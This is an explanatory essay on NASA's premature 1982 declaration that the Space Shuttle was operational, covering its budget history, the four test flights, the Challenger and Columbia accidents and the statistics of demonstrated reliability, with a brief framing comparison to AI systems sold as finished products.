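# Declaring the Space Shuttle operational while it was still experimental, and whether AI developers repeat the mistake

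## The Shuttle, the promise of routine flight, and what "operational" means

The Space Shuttle was a partly reusable American spacecraft that NASA flew from April 1981 to July 2011. It took off like a rocket, carried people and cargo into orbit, and glided back to a runway. On 4 July 1982, at the end of the Shuttle's fourth mission, President Ronald Reagan announced that it would be "fully operational" from the next flight. After a fatal accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) described the Shuttle as "a developmental vehicle that never achieved the fully operational status" that NASA and the country had given it. The Board's *Executive Summary* listed the mischaracterization of the Shuttle as operational among the organizational causes of the accident, along with schedule pressure and years of tight budgets.

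The dispute over the word "operational" is about whether there was enough evidence that the Shuttle's testing was finished. Once a vehicle has finished its testing, it can run to a timetable, carry paying cargo and take passengers. If it does these things earlier, its customers and passengers are part of the test, whether or not anyone has told them. The same question now arises for companies that sell AI systems as finished products while they are still finding out how those systems behave.

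### The vehicle

The orbiter, the part most people picture, was a winged craft about the size of a DC-9 airliner, with a crew cabin and a 60-foot cargo bay. Its three main engines burned liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen from a large external tank, which fell away on every flight and was not reused. Two solid-fuel boosters attached to the sides of the tank added thrust for the first part of the climb and could not be shut down once lit. They then parachuted into the sea, where crews recovered them for reuse.

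The orbiter's airframe was made largely of aluminium and had to survive the heat of re-entry. *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999), a NASA history, gives aluminium's temperature limit as 300 °F. About 30,000 heat-shield tiles protected most of the surface, and 44 carbon-composite panels lined the front edges of the wings, where the heat was worst.

The two pilots on each of the first four flights had ejection seats. Crews who flew between late 1982 and January 1986 had no means of escape. From 1988, crews carried parachutes for leaving an orbiter that was still gliding under control. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA accepted a design without a crew escape system because it believed, before the Shuttle had flown, that the vehicle would be far safer than any other spacecraft.

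Two Shuttle accidents each killed a crew of seven. On 28 January 1986, a joint in one of Challenger's solid rocket boosters failed, and the vehicle broke up 73 seconds after launch. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up during re-entry because its left wing had been damaged at launch. A piece of insulating foam from the external tank had struck the wing and opened a hole, and during re-entry hot gas entered the hole and melted the structure inside.

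### Five words that are easy to confuse

A vehicle is "operational" when its owner regards testing as finished and schedules, staffs and sells its flights as a regular service. It is "developmental", or "experimental", while people are still learning from each flight how it behaves, so every flight is also a test, whatever it carries. A "flight test", more narrowly, is a flight whose main purpose is to find out how the vehicle behaves.

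"Certified" means that a responsible body has formally found that a design meets written requirements. That finding can rest on tests, calculation or both, and it can be no better than the requirements and the evidence behind it. "Reliable" describes how often a vehicle works over many attempts. A president can declare a vehicle operational in a speech, and an agency can certify it, but neither changes how often it will fail.

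The Shuttle was in regular use in 1985, when four orbiters flew nine missions, the most in any year up to then. Yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged that the vehicle in those years was "still in its early flight-test stage", with its operators learning its strengths and weaknesses on each flight and changing what they could while trying to fly more often.

A certified part can still be unsafe. NASA had certified the joint whose failure destroyed Challenger, but the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that NASA had not tested the joint adequately and that the engineers who worked with it did not understand its design well. The commission recommended that NASA redesign and recertify the joint.

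Frequent flights do not make a vehicle operational either. Heppenheimer describes how three X-15 rocket aircraft made 198 powered flights between 1959 and 1968, sometimes with only six working days between one flight and the next. After each flight, ground crews spent about two days inspecting the aircraft for cracks, leaks and overheating. The X-15 remained a research aircraft throughout, although it flew more often than the Shuttle ever would.

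### Why NASA needed fifty flights a year

NASA first wanted the Shuttle as transport for a larger program. In the late 1960s the agency hoped to follow the Apollo moon landings with a space station for 12 people by 1975, then stations for 50 and 100, then bases on the moon and a voyage to Mars. President Richard Nixon turned down the stations, leaving the Shuttle without its planned destination, and told his staff to cut the agency's budget.

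The new justification was lower cost. George Mueller, who ran human space flight at NASA, told a symposium in October 1969 that the goal was to cut the price of reaching orbit from $1,000 a pound to between $20 and $50. He and others took airlines as their model. Preparing and launching a single Saturn V, the Apollo moon rocket, took a ground crew of 20,000 people, and Mueller wanted onboard computers to diagnose faults and replace much of that labour. American Airlines and Pan American joined the industrial teams that studied Shuttle designs in 1970.

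A reusable vehicle costs a great deal to develop and, if all goes well, little to fly, so whether it saves money depends on how often it flies. The Bureau of the Budget, the White House office that checked agencies' spending plans, made savings harder to show by discounting them, which means counting a dollar saved in the future as worth less than a dollar spent today. A saving *S* that arrives after *t* years has a present value of *S*/(1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. At 4 per cent, $1,000 saved ten years from now is worth about $675 today. At the 10 per cent that the Bureau wanted NASA to use, it is worth about $386. The Shuttle's costs would come in the 1970s and its savings in the 1980s, so a high rate shrank the savings much more than the costs.

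In August 1969 the Bureau compared the Shuttle with the Titan III, an existing rocket that flew once and was thrown away. Heppenheimer reproduces the results, which cover spending from 1970 to 1985:

| Flights per year | Saving from the Shuttle, undiscounted | Saving at a 10% discount rate | Discount rate at which the Shuttle breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | $6.0 billion | –$0.2 billion | 9% |
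| 45 | $5.0 billion | –$0.4 billion | 8% |
| 36 | $1.5 billion | –$1.1 billion | 4% |
| 28 | $0.5 billion | –$1.3 billion | 1.5% |

Even at 55 flights a year, the Shuttle narrowly missed the Bureau's target, and at 28 it fell far short. Heppenheimer concludes that, under these rules, the best way to justify a Shuttle was to forecast as many flights as possible.

To reach such numbers NASA had to carry everyone's satellites, especially the military's, which gave the Department of Defense a say in the design. It wanted a 60-foot cargo bay and the ability to return to a West Coast launch site after a single polar orbit. Because the Earth turns during that orbit, the orbiter would have to steer 1,100 miles east on its way down, which required large delta wings and a stronger heat shield. With military, scientific and commercial cargo all on one vehicle, the planned total came to 50 missions a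 year.

NASA then hired the economists Klaus Heiss and Oskar Morgenstern, of the firm Mathematica, to analyse the Shuttle's economics independently. *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System* (Heiss and Morgenstern, 1972) assumed either 514 or 624 flights between 1979 and 1990, which is 43 or 52 a year. For 514 flights, it estimated benefits of $10.2 billion and costs of $7.5 billion at a 10 per cent discount rate, and it put the break-even point at about 25 to 30 flights a year. It concluded, in capital letters, that development was economically justified.

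Their forecast had some basis in past launches. By their count, the United States had launched the equivalent of 61 Shuttle flights a year in the later 1960s. But much of that traffic was Corona spy satellites, which, as Heppenheimer points out, the Air Force was about to replace with a more capable type that it would launch far less often. Most of the projected savings also came from the satellites rather than from cheaper launches. Astronauts would bring satellites home, refurbish them and send them up again, and designers freed from tight weight limits would build them more cheaply. Nobody had done any of this. Joseph McGolrick, a NASA manager who watched colleagues produce the agency's earlier estimates of such savings, remembered the exercise as "totally subjective".

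In *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973), Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office could not say whether the Shuttle would save money. During their review, NASA raised its forecast from 581 flights to 779, and the claimed saving rose from $5.2 billion to $16 billion. NASA also told the auditors that its position had long been that economics was not the main justification for the Shuttle.

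GAO's auditors noticed that NASA, in deciding that five orbiters were enough, had assumed it would lose no more than one in the first 1,000 flights. They compared this with the loss rates of other aircraft. Rates like those of commercial airlines or the X-15 implied losing one or two orbiters over 581 flights, while the early record of the F-111, a military jet, implied losing about twelve. GAO warned that none of these was a close match and concluded only that NASA might be optimistic. NASA lost its first orbiter, Challenger, on the Shuttle's 25th flight.

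### The budget ceiling and the solid boosters

The design NASA first took to the White House was fully reusable. A piloted booster somewhat larger than a Boeing 747 would carry the orbiter partway to space and fly home. In May 1971 the Office of Management and Budget told NASA to expect no more than $5 billion over five years for any new development. One contractor, McDonnell Douglas, estimated that developing a fully reusable Shuttle would cost $9.82 billion.

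Engineers found much of the saving by moving the fuel outside the orbiter. Liquid hydrogen is so light that it makes up only a seventh of the propellant's weight but nearly three-quarters of its volume. Putting the hydrogen, and later the oxygen too, in a cheap throwaway tank allowed a smaller booster and a much smaller orbiter, with less surface to protect from heat. Heppenheimer treats this as good engineering as well as a way to save money.

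The choice of booster was more plainly a matter of money. NASA preferred liquid fuel, and in early January 1972 it estimated that a Shuttle with liquid-fuelled boosters would cost $5.5 billion to develop and $7.7 million per flight. By March the development estimate had risen to $6.21 billion, well over the limit the White House had set by then. A version with solid boosters would cost $5.15 billion to develop but $10.4 million per flight. NASA chose the solid boosters, accepting a higher cost per flight for as long as the Shuttle flew in exchange for lower development costs in the 1970s.

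These figures, which Heppenheimer takes from White House budget memos, suggest that the best-known cost estimate for the Shuttle mixes two designs. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that NASA promised a Shuttle for $5.15 billion that would cost $7.7 million a flight, apparently combining the development cost of the solid-booster design with the flight cost of the liquid-booster design. The promise was rash even without that error, and the board adds that many people in the budget office knew at the time that the studies behind it were too optimistic.

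No piloted spacecraft before the Shuttle had used solid boosters. In February 1972 McDonnell Douglas, which favoured them, reviewed 2,128 firings of solid motors and found 13 failures of kinds that mattered for the Shuttle, or about one in 160. The company thought the crew could abort the launch safely in most such cases, except when hot gas burned through the casing next to the tank or the orbiter. That might happen without timely warning and leave no way to abort. It was most likely at the joints between the segments that make up a large solid motor, so the company proposed thicker insulation and two rubber O-rings at each joint.

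### "By routinizing it"

Nixon approved the Shuttle on 5 January 1972. In a statement that NASA issued the next day in *Planned Development of the Space Shuttle Vehicle* (1972), he said the Shuttle would "revolutionize transportation into near space, by routinizing it", and that men and women with work to do in space would "commute" there without years of training. James Fletcher, the head of NASA, added that by the end of the decade the country would be able to send people and equipment up "routinely, on a moment's notice if necessary". In the accompanying fact sheet, NASA put the cost at under $10 million a flight and said passengers would need no special flight training, so scientists, doctors, artists and photographers could all go.

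NASA was already using the word "operational" for a date on the schedule. Nixon expected a first crewed flight by 1978, with the Shuttle "operational a short time later". A few weeks afterwards, in the brochure *Space Shuttle*, NASA planned test flights from 1976, crewed orbital tests in 1978 and an operational vehicle before 1980. Woods (2003) cites an earlier, more ambitious plan for an operational Shuttle in the second half of 1977 and 75 flights a year by the end of the decade. These announcements placed operational status after the test flights but included no criteria for what the tests had to show first.

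Nixon may have cared little about the economics. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributes his decision to jobs in important states in an election year, and to Fletcher's argument that America could not stay out of space while others had people there. According to Heppenheimer, Nixon agreed at his meeting with Fletcher that the Shuttle was a good investment, but said the country would have to build it even if it was not. In January 1976, five years before the first launch, Fletcher (1976) was still writing that trips to and from low orbit would become "routine and relatively inexpensive".

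### Testing the parts and calculating the whole

Nixon's statement had also promised "a cautious evolutionary approach" to development. But NASA was less cautious in certifying the Shuttle than it had been with its earlier spacecraft. It tested the main engines, boosters, external tank and orbiter separately on the ground, but relied on what the Columbia Accident Investigation Board calls "analytical models, not flight testing" to certify the assembled vehicle.

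In this kind of method, engineers measure how each part behaves on a test stand, feed the measurements into a mathematical model of the complete vehicle, and calculate the forces, vibration and heating it should meet in flight. If the results fall within the requirements, the design passes. The method is respectable, and there may be no full substitute for it with a machine this large. But it can miss effects that parts have on one another, because the model includes only those its builders thought of and knew how to describe.

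The Shuttle's only flights before its first launch were the Approach and Landing Tests. A Boeing 747 carried the orbiter Enterprise to 25,000 feet and released it, and a crew glided it down to the runway. NASA learned that the orbiter handled well at low speed and could land safely, but the tests did not cover launch or the heat of re-entry.

NASA made no uncrewed test flight to orbit, which the board calls "a significant change in philosophy" from earlier American spacecraft. The programme had time for one, at least by the calendar, since budget cuts and trouble with the engines and tiles delayed the first launch from March 1978 to the spring of 1981. But the delay worried NASA. In March 1979 it flew Columbia from the factory in California to the launch site in Florida with only 24,000 of its 30,000 tiles in place, to make the launch still appear to be on schedule.

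An aircraft maker would have gone about it differently, partly because of physics. Designers and pilots take an aircraft a little faster or higher than before, study what happened, and then go further. Aviation advanced this way from the Wright brothers' tens of miles an hour to the 4,520 that an X-15 reached in 1967. A rocket bound for orbit can't build up speed over a series of flights in this way, because it must reach about 17,500 miles an hour or fall back to Earth. It needs its full performance on the first attempt, and its designers can start small only with the cargo.

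Rocket makers also have much less experience to draw on than aircraft makers. The board counted just over 4,500 attempts to reach orbit since 1957, nearly all with single-use rockets, compared with more than a million aircraft built in the first 50 years of aviation. It put the failure rate of rockets at 2 to 5 per cent, regardless of manufacturer or country.

The first Shuttle to reach orbit carried two astronauts, John Young and Robert Crippen, although the physics did not require a crew. They took off in Columbia on 12 April 1981, and their 54-hour flight was the first test of launch, orbit and re-entry together. An empty Shuttle would have had to reach the same speed and survive the same heat, so it could have tested the calculations without risking lives.

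## Four test flights and the declaration of July 1982

NASA planned six test flights for Columbia. When it named the first four two-man crews in March 1978, it announced "a series of six orbital flight tests, each of increasing complexity" (quoted in AmericaSpace's *'To Fly the First One'*, 2018). NASA's *45 Years Ago* (2023) gives the same number. The first four flights were to land at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and the last two at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where the Shuttle had its own runway.

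NASA flew only four of the six planned test flights. In a booklet on the finished test programme, it treated four as the complete series and didn't explain why it had dropped the other two. It did list landing in Florida among the things nobody had yet tried.

### The four flights

NASA's method was to increase the strain on the vehicle by a planned amount each time. One measure was the peak pressure of the air on the Shuttle as it climbed. NASA had set the limit for operational flights at 819 pounds per square foot, and the booklet shows how it approached that limit:

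| Flight | Dates | Length | Peak air pressure (lb per sq ft) | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-1 | 12–14 April 1981 | 54 hours | 607 | 74% |
| STS-2 | 12–14 November 1981 | 54 hours | 640 | 78% |
| STS-3 | 22–30 March 1982 | 8 days | 650 | 79% |
| STS-4 | 27 June–4 July 1982 | 7 days | 703 | 86% |

The main aim of STS-1 was to reach orbit and return safely. John Young and Robert Crippen carried little besides measuring instruments. They opened and closed the cargo bay doors, which had to open in orbit so that radiators could shed the orbiter's heat, and had to close before re-entry. The Christian Science Monitor's *A brief look at the four Space Shuttle flights* credited them with meeting all 135 of the flight's objectives.

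The flight also exposed several wrong predictions. When the solid boosters lit, the shock in the parts of the vehicle nearest the launch pad was up to four times as strong as engineers had expected. NASA had been pouring water into the trenches under the rockets to absorb the sound. Engineers then sent the water straight into the exhaust and laid water-filled troughs over the openings. On the second launch, the pressure fell to between 20 and 30 per cent of its earlier level.

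Columbia was also about 10,000 feet higher than planned when its main engines cut off, because wind-tunnel models could not reproduce how hot exhaust gases kept burning in the open air. On the way down, a flap at the tail had to tilt to 14 degrees to keep the orbiter at the right angle, when engineers had predicted 8 or 9. The onboard computers made the correction automatically, but NASA had certified the assembled Shuttle largely by calculation, and the first flight had already shown gaps in those calculations.

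Columbia returned with 16 tiles missing and 148 others damaged, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. *NASA Historical Data Book Volume V* (Rumerman, 1999) lists about 400 tiles with minor damage, perhaps because inspectors later counted smaller marks. The missing tiles came from the engine pods at the rear, which did not get as hot as other areas. NASA had not given these tiles the strengthening treatment it used on tiles in critical places.

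Cameras and crews recorded ice and insulation falling from the external tank during the test flights. NASA blamed this, along with debris thrown up from the launch pad, for most of the tile damage. It cleaned the pad and removed some of the fittings where ice formed. It had to replace some 300 tiles after STS-1 and fewer than 40 after STS-4, so the problem seemed to be coming under control. Insulation from the tank caused the loss of Columbia in 2003.

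STS-2 began more than a week late because of a clogged oil filter. Joe Engle and Richard Truly were supposed to stay up for 124 hours, but one of the three fuel cells that made the orbiter's electricity failed soon after they reached orbit, and they came home after 54. The failure did show that two fuel cells could power the orbiter. The crew had also flown a used Shuttle to orbit and back, one of the main things NASA wanted to prove. Rumerman reports that they met about 90 per cent of the major test objectives but completed only 60 per cent of the in-orbit tests that needed the crew. They tested the robot arm for the first time, without picking anything up, and left some of its tests for the next crew.

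On STS-3, Jack Lousma and Gordon Fullerton pointed different parts of Columbia at the Sun for hours at a time to test how the orbiter handled heat and cold. After 23 hours in shadow, one of the cargo bay doors would not latch. Apparently the cold had bent the orbiter slightly, curving its nose and tail towards each other, so the door no longer fitted. The crew faced the bay to the Sun for 15 minutes, rolled the orbiter slowly to even out the temperature, and got the door shut. NASA made this the standard procedure.

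The flight lasted a day longer than planned. Rain had flooded the landing site at Edwards, and high winds then delayed the landing at the backup site in New Mexico. The autopilot flew Columbia down to 130 feet before Lousma took over. After an error in the angle of the nose, NASA decided that crews should not take control so close to the ground.

Before STS-4, hail and heavy rain hit Columbia on the launch pad. The hail pitted the tiles, which soaked up about 1,200 pounds of water. Ken Mattingly and Hank Hartsfield still took off on time, a first for a Shuttle crew. In orbit they turned the orbiter's underside to the Sun for long periods to dry the tiles, because ice might have cracked them. The cargo bay door stuck again after a cold spell, and the same fix worked.

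NASA lost both boosters on that flight, the last before the declaration. Explosive bolts were supposed to release each booster's parachutes when it hit the sea, but NASA concluded that vibration had set the bolts off too early. The boosters hit the water too fast and sank. NASA examined them by remote camera but did not raise them, so its engineers could not take them apart, and three and a half years later the failure of a booster joint destroyed Challenger.

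In AmericaSpace's *'What's Tab November?'*, Mattingly also recalls hearing "in no uncertain terms" that he would land on the Fourth of July, whatever day he took off, because the President would be there. He summed up the message as "if you didn't do any of your test mission, that's okay". He was looking back years later and may have been half joking. The deadline did no obvious harm, since NASA's *STS-4 Orbiter Mission Report* describes the mission as "flown as planned". But if he remembered correctly, officials set the date of the celebration before the last test flight had produced any results.

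### The ceremony at Edwards

Reagan spoke near the runway a little after 11 that morning. According to the transcript at the Reagan Library (1982), he compared the landing to the driving of the golden spike that completed the first transcontinental railroad. "The test flights are over," he said. From the next flight on, Columbia "and her sister ships" would be "fully operational, ready to provide economical and routine access to space".

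Reagan declared the whole fleet operational on the record of Columbia, the only orbiter that had been to space. Challenger, the second orbiter, took off for Florida on the back of a Boeing 747 during the ceremony and did not make its first spaceflight until April 1983.

Hartsfield echoed the President, telling the crowd that the country now had "a fully operational space transportation system" and that Columbia had performed "far beyond my expectations". Mattingly, who did not use the word "operational", called the Shuttle "a first stepping stone" and thanked the thousands of engineers who had made it work.

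On the same day, Reagan released a national space policy that made the Shuttle the main launcher for military and civil government missions. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident quotes the policy's first priority for the programme, which was "to make the system fully operational and cost-effective". Reagan was telling the crowd that the Shuttle would be fully operational from its next flight, but under his policy this was work NASA still had to do.

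James Beggs, the head of NASA, also described this as unfinished work when he told a Senate subcommittee on 5 May 1982, after the third flight, that NASA's highest priority was "to complete development of the Shuttle and turn it into an operational system". Only one more flight took place before the ceremony at Edwards. In September 1983, Beggs was asking for a space station. He said there was no compelling reason to start in one particular year, but "the point that we have made is that the Shuttle is now operational".

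### A space station and a European rival

Beggs's argument for the station fits the first of two reasons the Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives for declaring the Shuttle operational so early. NASA wanted the President to approve a space station quickly, and in the board's view the project would not move forward while people still regarded the Shuttle as developmental. Reagan gave the agency some encouragement at Edwards, where he spoke of "establishing a more permanent presence in space".

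The second reason was Ariane, a European rocket that could launch the same commercial satellites as the Shuttle. European governments decided in 1973 to develop it, and it first flew in December 1979. By 1982 it was competing with the Shuttle for contracts, and NASA still hoped that income from satellite owners would cover some or all of the Shuttle's operating costs. Those owners would have had good reason to hesitate over a vehicle still in testing.

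The board, writing 21 years later, cites no document for either motive. The evidence for the first is stronger, because Beggs made the connection himself. The second is plausible, and NASA's choice of cargo and slogan for the next flight supports it. Neither motive concerned the Shuttle's condition, though a manager could have wanted a station and satellite contracts and also believed that the Shuttle was ready.

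### What changed on STS-5

Columbia flew again in November 1982 with two communications satellites, one for Telesat Canada and one for the American company Satellite Business Systems. The crew's theme was "We Deliver". UPI's *1982 Aviation News* concluded that "the shuttle was indeed operational" because it was carrying satellites for paying customers for the first time. That was a fair description of how NASA was using the shuttle, but carrying paying customers' satellites did not show that testing was complete. A commercial experiment by McDonnell Douglas had already flown on STS-4, which was a test flight.

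Four people were aboard, twice as many as before. Two of them, Joe Allen and Bill Lenoir, were the first "mission specialists", astronauts trained to release satellites, work the robot arm and make spacewalks. They were to make the first spacewalk of the Shuttle programme, but NASA cancelled it because their spacesuits malfunctioned.

Columbia had two ejection seats, which could not have saved a crew of four. NASA left them in the orbiter for STS-5 and removed them afterwards. According to Rumerman, removing them also ended the need for astronauts to wear pressure suits during launch. NASA was taking away emergency equipment while treating the flights as routine.

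Some testing continued. Columbia kept its flight-test instruments until after STS-5, and NASA planned to keep similar ones on the boosters through STS-10. NASA also changed the booster parachutes so that they stayed attached until a recovery crew arrived.

### What the Shuttle had to prove

NASA's booklet comes closest to defining "operational" in stating that, after STS-4, the needs of the cargo would take precedence over testing the spacecraft. Rumerman gives the same account. This gave managers a priority for operational flights but set no standard that the Shuttle had to meet before being called operational.

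The four flights included more than 1,100 tests and sets of measurements, and NASA reported that it had accomplished nearly 95 per cent of the programme's objectives. But the booklet gives no pass mark, such as a minimum number of flights or a maximum number of serious faults, though NASA may have had one internally.

The figure of 95 per cent is also less impressive than it sounds. NASA counted many parts as tested if they did their job in flight. If a valve or a tile worked normally, it considered the design verified. That is reasonable as a first check, but a part can work on four flights and still fail too often to be safe. NASA had also left much of the Shuttle's intended work outside the test programme. The table compares what the crews had done by July 1982 with what NASA and the military wanted the vehicle to do:

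| | Most demanding test by July 1982 | Intended capability |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo carried to orbit | about 11,000 kg | 29,250 kg |
| Load on the robot arm | under 450 kg | 29,250 kg |
| Steering to one side during re-entry | 580 miles | 1,100 miles |
| Crew | 2 | 7 |

Nobody had yet made a spacewalk from the Shuttle, serviced a satellite or flown with Spacelab, the European laboratory built to fit in the cargo bay. No crew had landed in a crosswind or let the autopilot fly all the way to the runway. NASA acknowledged this in the booklet, which describes STS-5 as the start of the operational era and then adds that many tests remained.

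The record was also short. The four flights lasted about 470 hours in total, nearly all in orbit. Launch and re-entry put much more strain on the vehicle, and NASA had done each four times in 15 months. Test pilots can take off and land an ordinary aircraft several times in a day.

NASA still had a serious case for ending the test series. All four crews had come home safely. By NASA's account, almost every system had performed as designed or better, and the orbiter had flown much as the wind-tunnel tests predicted. Its structure had withstood heat and cold better than expected. Engineers had found faults and fixed them, and the fixes had worked. NASA had shortened the preparation between flights from 188 days before STS-2 to 75 before STS-5, although in 1975 it had projected 10 working days.

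Any test programme has to stop at some point, because even a twentieth flight would have taught NASA something. Each launch was expensive, and satellites were waiting to be launched. A manager could reasonably have decided in 1982 to start using the Shuttle for useful work while engineers went on studying it.

But that is an argument for carrying satellites, and NASA could have carried them while still calling the Shuttle developmental. It could have told customers that they were buying space on a vehicle still being tested, and planned its flights and crews accordingly. Doing so would have weakened NASA's position against Ariane and its case for the space station.

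Regular service also required things that no test flight could supply. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident listed routine maintenance and inspection between flights, a stock of spare parts, and training facilities able to handle many crews. It found that the operational era "came suddenly", and that in some areas NASA had not prepared enough for what being operational might involve.

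## What a run of successful flights proves about reliability

Columbia's four safe returns showed that a Shuttle could reach orbit and come home, but gave much less information about how often one would fail. Statisticians can calculate how limited that information is from the number of flights alone, if they assume that every flight carries the same risk and that one flight's result does not affect the next.

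### What the count can show

Let *p* be the chance that a flight ends in the loss of the vehicle. The chance of one safe flight is then 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a long unbroken run takes a lot of luck. By convention, statisticians allow for luck of up to one chance in 20, and look for the value of *p* at which the run would have been exactly that lucky:

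(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This value is the 95 per cent upper bound. If the true risk were any higher, an unbroken run of successes that long would happen less than one time in 20, so the run is evidence against a higher risk but doesn't rule out any lower one.

For four flights, 0.05^(1/4) is about 0.47, so the bound is 53 per cent. A vehicle slightly more likely to be lost than to return could still have completed STS-1 to STS-4 by luck. By January 1986 NASA had flown 24 missions without losing an orbiter, and the bound had fallen to about 12 per cent, or one loss in every eight or nine flights.

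Nobody at NASA thought the Shuttle was that dangerous, and the bound is no reason to think it was. The bound is the highest risk that the flights alone don't rule out. Someone who believed in 1982 that the risk was 1 in 100 may have had good reasons, but those reasons had to come from ground tests, calculations or the history of other rockets.

Rearranged, the formula gives the number of consecutive successes a vehicle needs to show a reliability of *R* with 95 per cent confidence. That number is ln 0.05 / ln *R*, where ln is the natural logarithm, or roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. Showing 98 per cent reliability takes 149 flights, and 99 per cent takes 299. Showing that the risk of failure is no more than 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000. At the 50 flights a year that NASA once planned, the Shuttle would have needed about three years to demonstrate 98 per cent, six years for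 99 per cent, and 6,000 years for 1 in 100,000.

A flight record demonstrates less reliability if it includes a loss or covers few flights. *Space Program Futures*, from the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, calculated the demonstrated reliability of American launchers when the Shuttle had flown 33 times with one loss. The Shuttle's success rate was 97 per cent, but its record showed with 95 per cent confidence only that its reliability was at least 86 per cent. The Delta rocket had a lower success rate, 93 per cent, but its record showed a reliability of at least 89 per cent because it had flown 182 times.

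### Adding what people believed beforehand

A manager deciding whether to launch may want a best estimate of the failure rate instead of a cautious upper bound. Bayesian statistics provides one by starting with a belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and revising it after each flight. The simplest prior, a uniform one, treats every failure rate from zero to 100 per cent as equally likely. After *n* successes and no failures, the estimated chance of failure on the next flight is then 1/(*n* + 2), which is 1 in 6 after four flights and 1 in 26 after 24.

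Few engineers would start with a uniform prior, because it makes a rocket that fails nine times in ten as plausible as one that fails once in ten. A simple way to use a better-informed prior is to add imaginary earlier flights to the record. If the prior is equivalent to *a* failures in *b* imaginary flights, the estimated failure rate after *n* real flights, all successful, is *a*/(*b* + *n*). The uniform prior is equivalent to one failure in two imaginary flights.

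Better-informed starting points come from the physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report of the presidential commission on Challenger, of which he was a member. A safety officer who had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets counted 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Working engineers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. The table treats each figure as one failure in that many imaginary flights:

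| Starting estimate | After 4 safe flights | After 24 safe flights | After 24 safe flights and a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (uniform prior) | 1 in 6 | 1 in 26 | about 1 in 14 |
| 1 in 25 (earlier solid rockets) | 1 in 29 | 1 in 49 | 1 in 25 |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1 in 104 | 1 in 124 | about 1 in 63 |
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 1 in 100,004 | 1 in 100,024 | about 1 in 50,000 |

After four flights, the estimated risk of failure still ranges from 1 in 6 to 1 in 100,004, depending almost entirely on the prior. The bottom row is an extreme case, because a manager might have believed the risk was 1 in 100,000 without being as sure of it as someone who had watched 100,000 launches. But a person who was that sure would hardly have changed their mind even after Challenger.

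The 24 successful flights could not settle the argument between engineers and managers. If the risk of loss was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, NASA had a 79 per cent chance of completing all 24 safely. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers claimed, success was almost certain. The run therefore favoured the managers' figure by only about 1.3 to 1, which is very weak evidence. The loss on the 25th flight was a thousand times more likely under the engineers' figure than under the managers'.

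### Flights that were not alike

This arithmetic assumes that each flight has the same, independent chance of failure, but the Shuttle's flights differed in ways that mattered. NASA modified the vehicle and its launch equipment between flights. For instance, it rebuilt the launch pad's water system after STS-1 and changed the booster parachutes after STS-4. A good repair makes the next flight safer than the record suggests, but it also means that the earlier flights tested a slightly different machine.

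NASA also increased the demands on the vehicle over time. According to Feynman, the main engines had been running at 104 per cent of their rated power for most of each climb, and NASA planned to raise that to 109 per cent for heavier cargo. Engineers supposed from data on the material that turbine blades would crack about twice as fast at the higher setting. Past flights at 104 per cent gave some evidence about the risk at 109, but each gave less than a flight at 109 would have.

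The vehicles also aged. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Round Trip to Orbit* (1989) warned that structural fatigue, wear and obsolescence would matter more as the orbiters approached 15 years of age. Launch conditions varied as well. Challenger took off on its last flight at 31°F, but no earlier Shuttle flight had launched with booster joints colder than 53°F. The 24 previous successes were therefore weak evidence that a launch in freezing weather would succeed.

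### What the near-failures showed

Counting successful flights means classing each one as a success or a failure, which hides close calls. STS-9 counted as a success in 1983, although two of its computers failed while the crew was preparing for re-entry, and one would not restart. During the landing, leaking fuel caught fire in the tail and damaged two of the units that powered the hydraulic controls. STS-51-F, in July 1985, also counted as a success, although faulty temperature readings shut down one of its three main engines less than six minutes after launch, and it reached a lower orbit than planned. Both appear among the close calls that Johnson (2012), in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, charted for NASA after the last Shuttle flight.

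The same chart lists gas-sealing problems in the solid boosters on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last. Hot gas had reached or leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal the boosters' joints. NASA's managers came to accept this damage, and they took some comfort from the fact that every flight had returned.

Feynman thought officials had mistaken evidence of danger for evidence of safety. On one flight, gas eroded an O-ring a third of the way to the depth at which it would fail, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. He compared the ring to a bridge designed to carry three times its expected load, as protection against surprises. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The designers had not meant the O-rings to erode, and nobody fully understood why they did, so nobody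 could rule out that the next erosion would be three times as deep.

A count of successes also depends on how failure is defined. Feynman showed this with the turbine blades in the main engines' high-pressure fuel pump. Under the original rule, NASA would certify a part for a given running time if two samples had run for twice that time without failing, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil aircraft, counted a cracked blade as a failure. Then blades began to crack, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit for flight, which gave up the margin of two. It also argued that a blade had failed only if it broke completely. By that definition no engine had ever failed, and cracks were for maintenance crews to find between flights. Feynman conceded that this might be right if cracks always grew slowly enough, but the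 engine's clean record now depended partly on the new definition.

Near-failures are valuable mainly because they happen on some flights and not others. Engineers could compare flights that had damaged seals with flights that had none, and ask what was different, years before there was an accident to study. Near-failures do not by themselves tighten the statistical bound. Fourteen flights with leaking seals and no disaster are still consistent with as many as 19 per cent of such flights ending in one.

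### The O-rings and the temperature

*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), by Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, examines what a statistician could have said on the night before Challenger's launch, using only the data that existed by then. NASA and its booster contractor spent three hours that evening on a conference call about whether the cold was dangerous.

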